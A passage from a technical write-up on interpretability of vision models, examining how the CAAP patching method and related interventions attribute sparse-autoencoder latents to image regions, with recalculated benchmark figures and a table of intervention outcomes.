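The values for keeping pixels are recalculated from the separate insertion and deletion scores, because the differences printed in the paper don't match them. The printed differences are lower, from 10.6 to 22.2, and make CAAP's advantage look larger. With the recalculated values, CAAP is still ahead on all four models, but only slightly on DeiT3. On ResNet-50 it scored 49.2, compared with 47.5 for removing pixels.

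The context that makes CAAP work can also make it select the wrong region. If a floor token has received information about a dog, copying the floor's states into a blank run may produce a high "dog" score, even though the floor's pixels show no dog. Izadi and colleagues stop at two-thirds of the network's depth to limit this mixing. They found that attention within an object was most dominant in the middle layers, and that copying states from later layers made the rankings worse. Wang and Lu's transformers reached lock-in at a similar relative depth, between 0.57 and 0.63, but the models and measurements differ too much to treat this as a general boundary.

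CAAP would need another change before it could test an SAE latent. Because an SAE encodes each token separately, copying a token's vector at the SAE's own layer reproduces the activation exactly. Every latent would then appear to be caused by the token where it peaks. The copying has to stop at an earlier layer, and the researcher should report which one. CAAP also scores each block separately, so it may miss a feature that needs evidence from two distant blocks.

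### Different interventions can point to different places

The test result for the floor latent depends on what the researcher alters and when. In this example, one layer copies information about the dog to the floor's token, and the SAE comes after that layer.

| Intervention | Latent over the floor |
|---|---|
| Fill the dog's pixels | off |
| Fill the floor patch with another piece of bare floor | on |
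| Drop the dog's token before the copying layer | off |
| Drop the dog's token after the copying layer | on |
| Replace the dog's token after the copying layer with its dog-free version | on |
| Replace the floor's token after the copying layer with its dog-free version | off |

The pixel tests show that the cause in the picture is the dog, while the late replacements show that the information inside the network is by then in the floor's token. These results are consistent, but a researcher who reported the last row as a region test would draw the box around the floor.

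Dropping a token early serves much the same purpose as filling its pixels, but it also redistributes attention among the remaining tokens. Replacing the token with its state from a matched image avoids this and needs no artificial fill inside the network. However, the matched image must be a convincing picture without the object, so the problems with image editing return.

For the "Despair" latent, a researcher could first cover the pills and check whether the latent switches off at the floor token. If it does, they could then leave the picture intact and replace the pills' tokens, one layer at a time, with their states from the covered image. The layer where this stops switching the latent off is roughly where the pills' tokens have finished passing on the information. Replacing the floor token and the class token in separate runs would then show whether the information went directly to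 the floor token or passed through the class token.
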